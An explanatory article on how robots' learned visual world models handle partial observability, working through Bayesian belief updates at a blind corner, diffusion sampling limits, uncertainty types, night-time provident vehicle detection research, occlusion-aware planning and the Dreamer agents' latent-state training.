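# How robots' learned visual world models imagine what they cannot see and weigh the possibilities

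## How a robot can hold several explanations for one ambiguous image

A robot that works from camera images sees only part of its surroundings, and a single image often fits more than one state of the world. Suppose a delivery robot has stopped at a blind corner after rain, and a reflection on the wet ground ahead grows brighter. A car may be coming up the side street with its headlights on. A faulty street lamp may be flickering back to life. Or the light may come from something else, a shop sign perhaps. The robot's camera cannot see round the corner, and the robot has to go or wait before the answer comes into view. (Engineers have built detectors for this very cue, the light that arrives before the car does.)

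A learned visual world model is one tool for such cases. It is a neural network trained on video or robot recordings that generates the scenes a camera might record next or from another position. At the corner, it would have to generate the scenes that fit the reflection, give each about the right probability, and revise those probabilities when the next image arrives. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may generate a convincing car and a convincing lamp but badly misjudge how likely each is.

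### What a world model is

The term "world model" has no settled definition, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory acknowledges in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). The team proposes defining it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing resources. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace an older, narrower usage to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a second module beside the controller learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

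The main useful part of this for a robot with a camera is a learned model that predicts what the robot would see next, or from another position, given what it has seen and its actions.

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) distinguishes the state of the world, a complete description of every object with its position and motion, from the observations that reach an agent, such as the pixels of a video frame. A video generator outputs observations. It can show headlights sweeping round a corner without containing any variable that stands for "car", so somebody has to add a *readout*, a rule or program that turns the generated frames into a named outcome or a measured quantity.

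A robot needs to fill in the present as well as forecast the future. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a world model that estimates what perception has missed about the current state and predicts plausible future states. A driver who hears metal smash nearby knows there has been an accident even with no vehicle in view, and a driver who slows at an intersection is allowing for the possibility that another car will run the stop sign. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) illustrates both kinds of inference with a photograph of a diver in mid-air, where there is probably a pool below the edge of the picture and there will soon be a splash.

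At the blind corner, the robot can't see whether a car is in the side street, though a pedestrian on the far pavement could. It also can't tell whether such a car would brake at the junction, because that isn't settled yet. Some models address only uncertainty about what is hidden in the present. For example, the model in *Predictive World Models from Real-World Partial Observations* (2023) takes a partly observed world and samples a diverse set of complete worlds that fit it.

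### Belief when the camera shows only part of the state

*Partial observability* means that an agent's sensors show only part of the state that matters, as is always the case with cameras. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a video as a partial and lossy trace of the world because the frame leaves out whatever is outside the view, and limited resolution and compression remove more. Different states of the world can therefore produce indistinguishable images.

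*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the framework that, according to Zidan and colleagues, most modern world models still use. Its opening example is a robot lost in an office building. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, with some chance that it is on the fifth. A single estimate with an error margin would centre somewhere between the two likely floors, where the robot probably is not. The robot therefore keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given everything it has observed so far.

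Keeping only the most probable state discards the degree of uncertainty, though Kaelbling and colleagues grant that this is sometimes good enough. A lost robot ought to act differently from one that knows where it is, for example by reading a sign or looking for a landmark. A full belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, also saves memory. If the robot computes it properly, past images and actions add no further information about the current state, so it doesn't need to store them.

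*Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (2026) examines which conclusions hold in every complete world compatible with the images, an approach that doesn't require probabilities. At the corner, "there is a source of light" may pass that test, but "the street is clear" does not. Images rarely rule out a car hidden behind some wall, so a robot that moved only on such certainties would hardly move. It also needs to know how much weight to give each compatible world.

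### Updating the belief

The numbers in this example are invented. The robot considers three *hypotheses*, or possible explanations for a brightening in its sensor input: a car is approaching, a faulty lamp is flickering, or neither. The *prior* is the probability the robot assigns to each hypothesis before it considers the new observation, here 0.10 for the car, 0.30 for the lamp and 0.60 for neither. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observation if a given hypothesis is true. The likelihood of this brightening is 0.60 for a car, 0.10 for a faulty lamp (which is dark most of the time) and 0.01 for neither.

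Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the belief after the observation:

$$P(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{image}) = \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{hypothesis}) \times P(\text{hypothesis})}{P(\text{image})}$$

The denominator is the sum of the products over all hypotheses, which makes the posteriors add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of brightening | Product | Posterior |
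| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.625 |
| Faulty lamp | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.3125 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.0625 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.096 | 1.00 |

The car started out a third as likely as the lamp and ends up twice as likely, because the brightening is six times as probable with a car as with a lamp.

The priors and likelihoods both matter, and both are hard to get right. In a yard where cars come a hundred times less often (prior 0.001, with the difference going to "neither"), the same brightening gives the car a probability of only about 0.016. The likelihood of 0.01 for "neither" is largely a guess, because that hypothesis covers everything nobody thought to list. With the original priors, raising it to 0.05 lowers the car's probability from 0.625 to 0.50, even though the car's own prior and likelihood stay the same.

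When the world can change between images, Zhu divides the calculation into a prediction and an update. The prediction applies a model of how the world changes, given the robot's last action, to the old belief. The result is the prior for the next moment, which the update combines with the new image using Bayes' rule. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot starts with belief 1/3 in each of the identical squares. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, with walls at both ends. It does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 over squares one, two and four. After a second attempt to move east, still without seeing the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot has seen nothing distinctive, but it is now fairly sure that it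 is in square four, because a move east from square two would probably have reached the goal.

### Predicting the next frame before it arrives

Back at the corner, the robot can also run the calculation forward. To keep things simple, suppose the hypotheses themselves do not change between frames and that the reflection will either brighten further or dim. Further brightening has probability 0.9 if there is a car, 0.3 if there is a faulty lamp and 0.5 otherwise. The predicted probability of a brighter frame is the average of these, weighted by the current belief:

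$$0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.3125 \times 0.3 + 0.0625 \times 0.5 = 0.6875$$

That forecast depends entirely on what the robot believes about the things it cannot currently see. The robot can also work out in advance how either frame would affect that belief.

| Hypothesis | Belief now | If the light brightens (0.6875) | If it dims (0.3125) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 0.625 | 0.818 | 0.20 |
| Faulty lamp | 0.3125 | 0.136 | 0.70 |
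| Neither | 0.0625 | 0.045 | 0.10 |

The average of the two possible posteriors for the car, each weighted by the probability of the frame that leads to it, is 0.6875 × 0.818 + 0.3125 × 0.20 = 0.625, which is the belief the robot started with. The same holds for the lamp and for "neither". The average must equal the starting belief because each term is the probability that the hypothesis and the frame occur together, and adding these over all frames gives the probability of the hypothesis.

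This gives an easy consistency check on a world model. If nearly all its imagined next frames would greatly raise the probability of a car, and no rare frame would sharply lower it, either the present belief is too low or the imagined frames are skewed. But a model with quite wrong likelihoods also passes if it uses the same ones throughout.

### Small probabilities decide the action

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 and waiting carries a penalty of 1. Suppose also that going while a car is coming always ends in a collision, and that waiting is safe. If the probability of a car is *p*, going has an average penalty of 100*p*, so waiting is better whenever *p* is above 0.01.

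So the robot should wait whether the probability of a car is 0.625 or 0.20, and it should have waited even at the prior of 0.10, before the ground brightened. Weighing the car against the lamp took up most of the arithmetic but doesn't change the decision. A model that estimates 0.70 when the right probability is 0.60 does no harm here, but one that estimates 0.005 when the right probability is 0.02 sends the robot into the road, with an average loss of 2 instead of the loss of 1 from waiting.

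The principle here is to average each action's loss over the whole belief and choose the action with the lowest average. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* likewise calls for planning over the full belief instead of only the likeliest trajectory. But *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that an action can be optimal under a belief and still turn out badly, because the belief may not match reality. Checking that match requires separate formal tests of *calibration*, the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often things happen. The paper also mentions the minimax approach, which guards against the worst case. Applied crudely to the corner, it would keep the robot waiting for as long as a car remained possible.

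What waiting buys is another look. If the next frame dims, the car falls to 0.20. A second dimmer frame takes it to about 0.036 and a third to about 0.005, and then the robot can go. (This treats each frame as fresh evidence once the cause is given. Consecutive video frames share most of their content, so a real robot would learn less from three of them than the arithmetic suggests.)

Kaelbling and colleagues analyse the same trade-off with the same penalties in their "tiger problem". An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100, opening the other earns a reward of 10, and listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the correct side 85% of the time. With one decision left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure. With no limit on the number of steps, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger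 two more times on one side than on the other, which corresponds to a belief of about 97%. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the margin has to be five. In this framework, an agent with poor sensors can still act, but it needs more observations first.

### How a diffusion model produces alternatives

All of this assumed that someone had written down the hypotheses and their probabilities. A visual world model usually generates scenes without listing either. Many current systems do this with a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into an image, video or 3D scene by removing the noise step by step.

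*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion as two opposite processes. One gradually adds noise to real data until only noise is left. The other, which the network has to learn, turns noise back into data. To generate an image, the program starts from random noise and applies the network repeatedly, so that coarse structure appears first and fine detail later. A world model also gives the network the robot's recent camera frames at every step, so that the result fits what the camera has recorded. Each result is called a *sample*. The same frames can yield different scenes when the starting noise differs, such as a car in one sample and a lamp in another.

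The randomness is there because, as Zidan and colleagues warn, deterministic models may blur over uncertain futures. If a street may or may not have a car in it, a network that must give one answer and is trained to minimize average squared error does best by averaging the two scenes. The result is a street with a semi-transparent car, which matches neither possibility.

In such a model, the probability of a car is the share of noise that the network turns into scenes with a car. As a simplified example, suppose the noise were a single number drawn from a standard bell curve, and the trained network turned every number above −0.32 into a scene with a car. About 62.5% of draws lie above −0.32, so about 62.5% of samples would show a car. In a real model, the noise consists of thousands of numbers or more, and nobody can write down the boundary between noise that produces a car and noise that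 produces a lamp. The program doesn't store the car's probability as a number that anyone could look up. The probability is also easy to change by accident. Lai and colleagues describe *guidance*, an extra term that steers the denoising towards what a user wants, which can change how often each outcome appears.

Diffusion models do permit a likelihood calculation, but for something else. In the version known as flow matching, the network supplies a velocity *v* that carries a noise point *x*₀ along a path to an image *x*₁. The log-likelihood of that image is

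$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v(x_t, t)\, dt$$

To compute an image's likelihood under a flow-based model, one runs the image backwards to the noise it would have come from, takes the probability density of that noise, and corrects for how much the flow stretched or squeezed the space. Ai, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* that this usually takes 100 to 1,000 runs of the network per image, while newer methods draw a sample in a few. They trained a network with an extra output that predicts the accumulated correction in large jumps, which reduced the computation for both sampling and likelihood by about two orders of magnitude on small images (CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 ImageNet). Even without this shortcut, the computed likelihood is normally an approximation, because both the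 trained network and the numerical integration are approximate, as *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) explains.

A likelihood applies to one exact image, but "a car is approaching" describes an enormous number of images, with cars of every colour at every distance and puddles in every arrangement. Even if the robot could compute each likelihood exactly and instantly, it would have to add up the density over all of these images to find the probability that a car is approaching. In practice, it can draw samples, apply a readout to each one and count how many show an approaching car.

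### What a handful of samples can miss

Counting samples works well for the car at 0.625 but badly for the small probabilities that decide the action. If a model gives an event a probability of 1%, the chance that 16 independent samples all miss it is 0.99 to the power of 16, or about 85%. A 95% chance of seeing the event at least once requires 299 samples.

With 16 samples, the smallest frequency above zero is one in sixteen, or 6.25%, which is too coarse for a robot with a 1% threshold. A count of zero does not show that an event is rarer than 1% either, because an event with a true probability of 17% still has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. Measuring an event's probability accurately takes far more samples than seeing it once. With 299 samples, the standard error on a 1% frequency is still almost 0.6 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 9,900 samples.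 The robot must generate each sample, which is an image or a whole video, while it stands at the corner.

Drawing more samples also brings the results closer to the model's odds, even if those odds are wrong. If cars really come 1% of the time and the model draws them 0.1% of the time, a set of 299 samples has about a 74% chance of containing no car. Extra computing cannot correct the model's odds, because the error is in what the network learned.

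### Two kinds of uncertainty

Two models can give the same probability of 0.625 for different reasons. One may have trained on plenty of footage of wet streets at night, in which this sort of brightening came from a car five times in eight. The other may have seen almost no wet streets and extrapolated poorly from dry ones. Researchers call the first model's uncertainty *aleatoric*, because the input does not settle the outcome, and the second's *epistemic*, because it comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

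The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as pure chance, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, the car behind the wall is a matter of chance only relative to one camera frame. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, despite its reputation as irreducible. For a robot, an additional feature may be as simple as the view from half a metre further on. Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and argue that machine-learning researchers use the two terms for so many different quantities that the scheme as a whole is no longer coherent.

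Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small example in which the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the standard definition. All training examples come from one place, where every label is a fair coin flip. At a second place, a hidden bit fixed in advance determines the label. However much data arrives from the first place, uncertainty about the second stays at one full bit, but a single observation at the second place removes it. The standard measure classes this uncertainty as epistemic, but the standard definition does not, because it counts only uncertainty that goes away with more data. Young resolves the conflict by asking which source of data would remove the uncertainty.

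Training on footage of a million other streets can improve the model's estimate of how likely a reflection at a corner like this one is to come from a hidden car, but it cannot reveal whether a car is behind this wall tonight. The robot might find out by rolling forward a little.

Young also warns about the most common way of estimating epistemic uncertainty, which is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. In one training regime, the disagreement provably shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. In Young's experiments, the estimate fell by three orders of magnitude although the true uncertainty had not changed. Five networks that all return 0.625 at the corner may simply have learned the same odds from the same footage.

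## Detecting an approaching car from its light before it is visible

Drivers at night often react to an oncoming car before they can see it. When its headlights brighten a guardrail or the trees at a bend, they dip their high beams. Camera systems in production cars react later because they look for the headlamps themselves. *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (Saralajew, Ohnemus et al., 2021) describes a test-group study in which drivers noticed oncoming vehicles on average 1.7 seconds before a production camera system did. Researchers at Porsche set out to close that gap by detecting a vehicle from the cues it causes before it comes into view, a task they called "provident" vehicle detection.

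### Labelling light that has no edges

The PVDN dataset contains 59,746 greyscale images from 346 scenes on rural roads at night. A test car's front camera recorded them at 18 frames per second during the driver study. Most scenes begin before there is any sign of the other vehicle and end once it has passed.

The reflections were hard to label. For an earlier set of about 700 images, the team had drawn a box around only the strongest reflection of each vehicle, and the network they trained on it raised many false alarms. Saralajew and colleagues suspect that some of these were real reflections that nobody had labelled. They asked seven experts to draw boxes around the same reflection and the same headlamp throughout one scene. The median overlap between an expert's box and the average box was 59.4% for the reflection and, surprisingly, only 52.0% for the headlamp, probably because of the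 glare around it.

For PVDN, annotators put a single point on the brightest spot of each light and recorded whether it was a headlamp or a reflection. They put another point where the hidden vehicle would come into view, usually the end of the visible road. Reflections and other indirect light make up about 49% of the labelled lights.

### From a bright patch to a warning

Ewecker, Asan and colleagues (2021), in *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, describe the complete detector. It halves the image's width and height, blurs it slightly and looks for pixels that are bright for their surroundings. With intensities between 0 and 1, a pixel of intensity *I* counts as bright if it exceeds

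$$T = \mu\left(1 + \kappa\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{1-\Delta}\right)\right), \qquad \Delta = I - \mu$$

where *μ* is the average intensity in a 19-pixel window around it and *κ* is 0.4. In a dark part of the picture, a pixel passes if it is nearly 40% brighter than its surroundings. A fixed threshold would miss faint reflections.

The program groups neighbouring bright pixels into boxes, which include almost everything that shines. A small neural network with 0.9 million parameters then examines each box with some of the surrounding image and scores from 0 to 1 whether the light belongs to an oncoming vehicle. The program keeps boxes that score above 0.5. It estimates distance by assuming that the road ahead is flat. The median estimate was 12% too far for headlamps and 32% too near for reflections. A tracker follows each light from frame to frame and reports it only after five detections, and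 only if a running average of its scores exceeds 0.5.

On 39 recorded sequences, this system detected the oncoming vehicle 1.6 seconds earlier on average than the production system, and about as early as a human driver. At 80 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres in that time. Without the tracker's delay, the lead was 2.1 seconds. The production system never detected the vehicle in 18 of the sequences, so its average covers only the other 21. The timing also ignores false alarms. The detection time is when a box first covers a labelled light of the right vehicle, so a detector that flagged every bright spot would appear very fast.

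On the test images, 85% of the boxes the detector accepted contained a labelled light (precision), and it found 80% of the labelled lights (recall). YOLOv5x, a general-purpose object detector with almost a hundred times as many parameters, reached 99% precision and 76% recall after training on the same data.

Ewecker and colleagues also drove the system on public roads, where it controlled the test car's high beam. In one scene, it first flagged a light half a second after the first visible glow. Trees kept hiding the other vehicle, so the tracker confirmed it only at 2.6 seconds. The production system detected it at 3.8 seconds. A false alarm in high-beam control does little more than leave a dark gap in the headlight beam. Ewecker and colleagues warn that the estimated positions may be too imprecise for emergency braking or steering.

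Street lamps and illuminated street signs both make the task harder. In *Combining Visual Saliency Methods and Sparse Keypoint Annotations to Providently Detect Vehicles*, Ewecker, Ohnemus and colleagues (2022) found that a standard method for finding whatever stands out in an image also picked out the signs, and they needed points marked by human annotators to exclude them. Brightness and contrast don't identify the source of a light, so the detector has to learn that from labels.

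### ShadowCam and the faint shadow at a corner

ShadowCam, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks beside a corner for changes on the ground that may be too faint for a person to see. Naser, Gilitschenski and colleagues tested it indoors on an autonomous wheelchair (*ShadowCam*, 2018). The program keeps the last ten frames and warps them to a common viewpoint using printed markers on the floor. It then crops each frame to the patch of floor where a shadow might fall and shrinks that patch to 100 × 100 pixels.

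Next, it subtracts the average of the ten frames from each frame and multiplies the difference by five. It marks a pixel as changed if its value lies more than two standard deviations from the frame's mean, removes isolated specks and adds up what is left. If the total exceeds a threshold set for that camera, typically equivalent to 1% to 2.5% of the pixels, the program classifies the sequence as "dynamic" and the wheelchair stops. Otherwise it classifies the sequence as "static". The method uses no learned probabilities, and the researchers chose the threshold by comparing the distributions of totals with and without somebody behind the corner.

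The researchers recorded about an hour of video at real corners and labelled a whole video "dynamic" if they had asked a person to walk around out of sight. The person sometimes stood still, so some "dynamic" labels are wrong. Average accuracy was about 70% at real corners and 80% at simulated ones. The team had tuned the program to avoid needless stops, so it missed people more often than it falsely detected them. At one corner the shadow fell outside the cropped patch, and accuracy was no better than chance.

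In *Infrastructure-free NLoS Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Cars* (2019), Naser, Gilitschenski and colleagues replaced the printed markers with software that estimates the camera's motion from the video, and put the system on a car in a dark garage. In one example, ShadowCam detected an approaching car 0.72 seconds before the test car's laser scanner (LiDAR) did. Its accuracy in the garage was about 86% on 125 short sequences. To get these results, the researchers marked the relevant patch of ground by hand and tuned the threshold to the garage's lighting. They also switched off the test car's headlights, because their moving light might have caused a false detection. A flickering lamp that lit part of the patch would probably cause one too, because the program checks only for change and doesn't identify cars.

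### From country roads to cities

Later work has moved to city streets, which are harder. Drivers anticipate an oncoming car 1.3 seconds before it comes into view on rural roads but only 0.3 seconds before in cities, according to figures that Ewecker, Ohnemus and colleagues cite. A city version of the PVDN dataset followed in 2023. Dataset Ninja's *PVDN Urban Dataset* page lists 14,688 images from 140 scenes in two medium-sized German cities, with the outlines of reflections marked pixel by pixel. Nearly half of the images contain no labelled reflection. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night in Urban Scenarios* (Ewecker, 2025) tested large pretrained image and video networks on the city task and reports promising results but too many false positives. City streets are full of lamps and shop windows, so false positives are perhaps to be expected.

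Other groups have used sensors that measure the hidden object more directly. *Seeing Around Street Corners* (2019) describes a Doppler radar whose signal bounces off house fronts and parked cars to reach road users out of sight. *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles* (2025) adds a camera to help work out the paths the radar signal took. *Enhancing Autonomous Navigation by Imaging Hidden Objects using Single-Photon LiDAR* (2024) reconstructs what is around a corner from the travel time of laser light that has bounced several times. A robot using this method took more efficient paths around hidden obstacles. At the delivery robot's corner, a Doppler radar could help distinguish an approaching car from a faulty lamp in a way that a camera can't, because the car's motion shifts the frequency of the returning signal and the stationary lamp doesn't.

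### Classifying the light or generating its causes

The Porsche network scores directly from the image whether a light comes from an oncoming vehicle. A world model instead starts from a possible cause, such as an approaching car or a failing lamp, and generates what the camera would record. A further step uses Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each cause is given the real frames.

The direct route is much faster. The full Porsche pipeline took 0.044 seconds per image on average, and a classifier can output a probability of 1% directly, whereas a generator needs hundreds of samples to estimate it.

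The score's calibration is also easy to check against the labels. If it is well calibrated, about 70% of patches scoring near 0.7 should be light from a car. Training encourages this because the loss function (binary cross-entropy) has its lowest expected value when the network returns the true probability. But Ewecker and colleagues report no calibration test, and precision at a single threshold does not distinguish a score of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

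Even a score that is well calibrated on the dataset might not be well calibrated elsewhere. The team selected scenes in which a vehicle approached, so cars are probably much more common in PVDN than on a quiet road at night. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the bright patches in training came from cars and the network gives a new patch a score of 0.8. On a road where only one bright patch in fifty comes from a car, the same evidence would give a probability of about 0.075.

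The tracker doesn't update the probability of a car correctly either, because it averages scores, so five frames at 0.7 still give 0.7. If the frames were independent evidence and the initial chance of a car were 50%, five such scores would justify a probability of about 0.99. Real frames share some evidence, so the correct probability lies between 0.7 and 0.99, higher than the average.

The larger limitation is that PVDN's detector has only two labels, light from an oncoming vehicle and everything else, so a low score doesn't distinguish the faulty lamp from the street sign. The score also doesn't predict how the light will change. If the robot could work out that a car's reflection should spread along the wall in the next frame while a lamp's should cut out, it would know what to look for. A classifier trained on video could learn to tell those two patterns apart, given enough labelled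 examples of both, but it would still have trouble with a cause that nobody had thought to label.

A world model learns how lights behave from unlabelled footage, so it doesn't need a label for every cause. However, that footage must include something similar, and the model must render wet ground and glare accurately enough for the comparison to be useful, whereas a classifier can ignore most of the picture.

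### Planning for a car that may not be there

A robot can also plan without estimating the probability that a car is coming. Many motion planners assume that a vehicle, often called a phantom vehicle, could be hidden just inside the edge of every blind spot. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) explains that these planners compute every position the phantom could reach in the next few seconds. The robot then plans a path that avoids those positions or leaves it room to stop.

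The simplest case is a stationary obstacle behind the crest of a hill. A vehicle with reaction delay *τ* and maximum braking *a* can stop within its visible distance *d* if its speed *v* satisfies

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a vehicle can stop within a 20-metre view from about 59 km/h and within a 10-metre view from about 40 km/h. Unlike the crude minimax rule, limiting its speed this way still lets the vehicle move.

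The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) drives as though the road were clear but always keeps a full-braking manoeuvre available. In simulation, it stopped in time when a stationary vehicle appeared behind a crest. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly pairs an exploratory path with a safe fallback, and sets speed limits according to the risk from phantom vehicles.

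Slowing down for phantoms, the road users that might be hidden from view, makes trips take longer. In *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a vehicle that did this took 1.48 times as long to cross an intersection as one that ignored phantoms, while its average collision rate fell by a factor of up to 6.14. The paper presents this as an improvement on earlier phantom methods, which often made vehicles overly cautious. Slowing down can also mean seeing a hidden car later. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), the cautious vehicle saw the car slightly later than the incautious one because it had braked further back, and it then let the car pass before turning.

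A planner that assumes a hidden car at every blind corner slows down as much in a deserted yard as on a busy street with the same view. Planners that estimate the probability of hidden traffic can be less conservative, but according to *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, they don't guarantee safety and can be computed only with a simplified set of states. A light detector could supply evidence for that estimate. Slowing down for a glow is fairly safe, but speeding up because there is no glow is riskier, since some cars drive without lights, as the ShadowCam team's own test car did in the garage.

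## How Dreamer predicts a hidden state before each image and corrects it afterwards

Dreamer, a family of learning agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, makes a prediction before each image arrives, whereas a headlight detector scores an image after the camera has taken it. Dreamer's world model computes probabilities for a *latent state*, a compact internal code for the scene, and corrects them once it has the image. These steps correspond to the prediction and the update in the street-corner arithmetic, but neural networks learn both from experience, without anyone writing down the hypotheses.

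### The recurrent state-space model

The design comes from PlaNet, a planning agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) presented in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. They called it a recurrent state-space model, and Dreamer kept it up to version 3. It splits what the model carries from step to step into a memory *h*, which a network computes without any randomness, and a latent state *z*, which the program draws from a probability distribution. With camera image *x* and action *a*, each time step runs as follows:

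| Part | Formula | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Carries the past forward, including the last action |
| Prior | $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ | Gives probabilities for the latent state before the image arrives |
| Posterior | $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | Gives new probabilities once the image is in |
| Decoder | $p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Redraws the image from the memory and the latent state |

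Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet with one part removed at a time. Without the random state, the model can produce only one future for each plan, and the agent did not learn the tasks. Without the separate memory, the agent did worse than with the full model, because a model that redraws its whole state at every step has trouble remembering anything for long. In one task, a cart can roll out of the camera's view, and the agent has to remember it.

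To look ahead, the program runs the memory and the prior repeatedly without images, feeding each sampled state back into the memory, so a car that appears in one step can carry over into the next. This takes little computation because the program doesn't have to draw any pictures. DreamerV2, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), simulates 2,500 such futures in parallel on a single graphics processor. That is well above the 299 samples needed for a good chance of seeing a 1% event.

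Dreamer learns its behaviour inside these imagined futures, which run for about 15 steps. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates the reward that will follow. An outcome that the model gives a 1% probability appears in about 1% of the futures, so its effect on reward is included in the average from which the actor learns. But when the robot acts, the actor receives the memory and one sampled latent state, not the whole distribution. If the posterior probability of a car is 0.625, three in eight samples contain no car, and only the memory could then give the actor information about a possible car. PlaNet has a similar weakness because it evaluates each candidate plan on a single sampled future, which will usually omit a 1% event.

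### What training does to the odds

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, has this loss for one time step, apart from terms for predicting the reward and the end of an episode:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(x \mid h, z) + \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}[\bar q \,\|\, p]\right) + 0.1 \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \bar p]\right)$$

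Inside the brackets, *p* is the prior and *q* the posterior. A bar marks the distribution that the term holds fixed while it adjusts the other. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The sum runs over the possible states. It is zero when the distributions agree, and its unit is the nat.

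The first term, reconstruction, penalizes a latent state from which the decoder cannot redraw the image. The decoder could not draw both a car and a lamp from the same latent state, so this term keeps apart hypotheses that look different. It does so in proportion to how many pixels differ, because the decoder's loss is essentially a squared pixel error. DreamerV2 did comparatively badly at the Atari game Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel. A faint reflection far down a wet street could be lost in the same way. Still, most of the learning comes from the image. When the researchers stopped it from shaping the latent state, scores fell on 51 of 55 games.

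The next term moves the prior towards the posterior. The prior that minimizes it is the average of all the posteriors that followed the same memory in training. If a light brightened in 30% of those cases and the encoder recognized it every time, the best prior probability of brightening is 0.3. Dreamer's probabilities therefore match the frequencies in its own experience, as far as the network can fit them.

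The last term moves the posterior towards the prior, which discourages the encoder from storing details that the memory could not have predicted. It has a low weight because an untrained prior predicts poorly. DreamerV2 introduced this unequal weighting, which did better than equal weighting on 44 of the 55 games and worse on 6.

The low weight also affects how sharply the posterior responds to an image. If the prior and the decoder stay fixed and the limit of 1 plays no part, the posterior that minimizes the loss is proportional to

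$$p(z \mid h) \times p(x \mid h, z)^{10}$$

whereas Bayes' rule has no exponent. Take an image that the decoder rates twice as likely under "brightening" as under "steady". Bayes' rule would raise a prior of 0.3 to 0.46, and this formula raises it to 0.998. In practice all the networks train together, and the decoder's assumed pixel noise is itself only a convention, so the real distortion could be larger or smaller. The sharpness of the posterior depends partly on settings that the engineers chose to make training work, and a robot should not treat it as a calibrated probability without a test.

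The form of the latent state also limits which hypotheses it can represent. PlaNet and the first Dreamer used a Gaussian, a bell curve with a single peak, which can't assign a probability of 0.7 to one outcome and 0.3 to a distant one with nothing in between. DreamerV2 replaced it with 32 variables that each take one of 32 classes. This version scored higher than the Gaussian one on 42 games and lower on 8. Hafner and colleagues do not know why, but one of their suggestions fits the averaging just described. Several class distributions average to another class distribution, which isn't true of separate bell curves.

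Class variables also have a limit, because the prior draws the 32 variables independently, given the memory. If two of them both encoded "car or lamp" with even odds, half the draws would combine a car in one with a lamp in the other. The last term of the loss penalizes such codes because the prior predicts them badly.

DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into both the prior and the posterior. With 32 classes, this keeps the probability of each class above about 0.0003, so the model always gives every state it can represent some probability.

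### Measuring surprise

Suppose that the latent state has only two values, and that the prior gives 0.7 to a steady light and 0.3 to a brightening one. The image arrives, and the posterior is 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is

$$0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.7} + 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.3} \approx -0.195 + 0.989 = 0.79 \text{ nats}$$

If the image had instead confirmed the steady light, with a posterior of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would have been only 0.12 nats. It can therefore serve as a measure of surprise, meaning how far an image has moved the belief. (In DreamerV3's loss, 0.79 nats would count as 1 and cause no adjustment, if this were the whole latent state. The limit keeps training from spending effort on corrections that are already small.)

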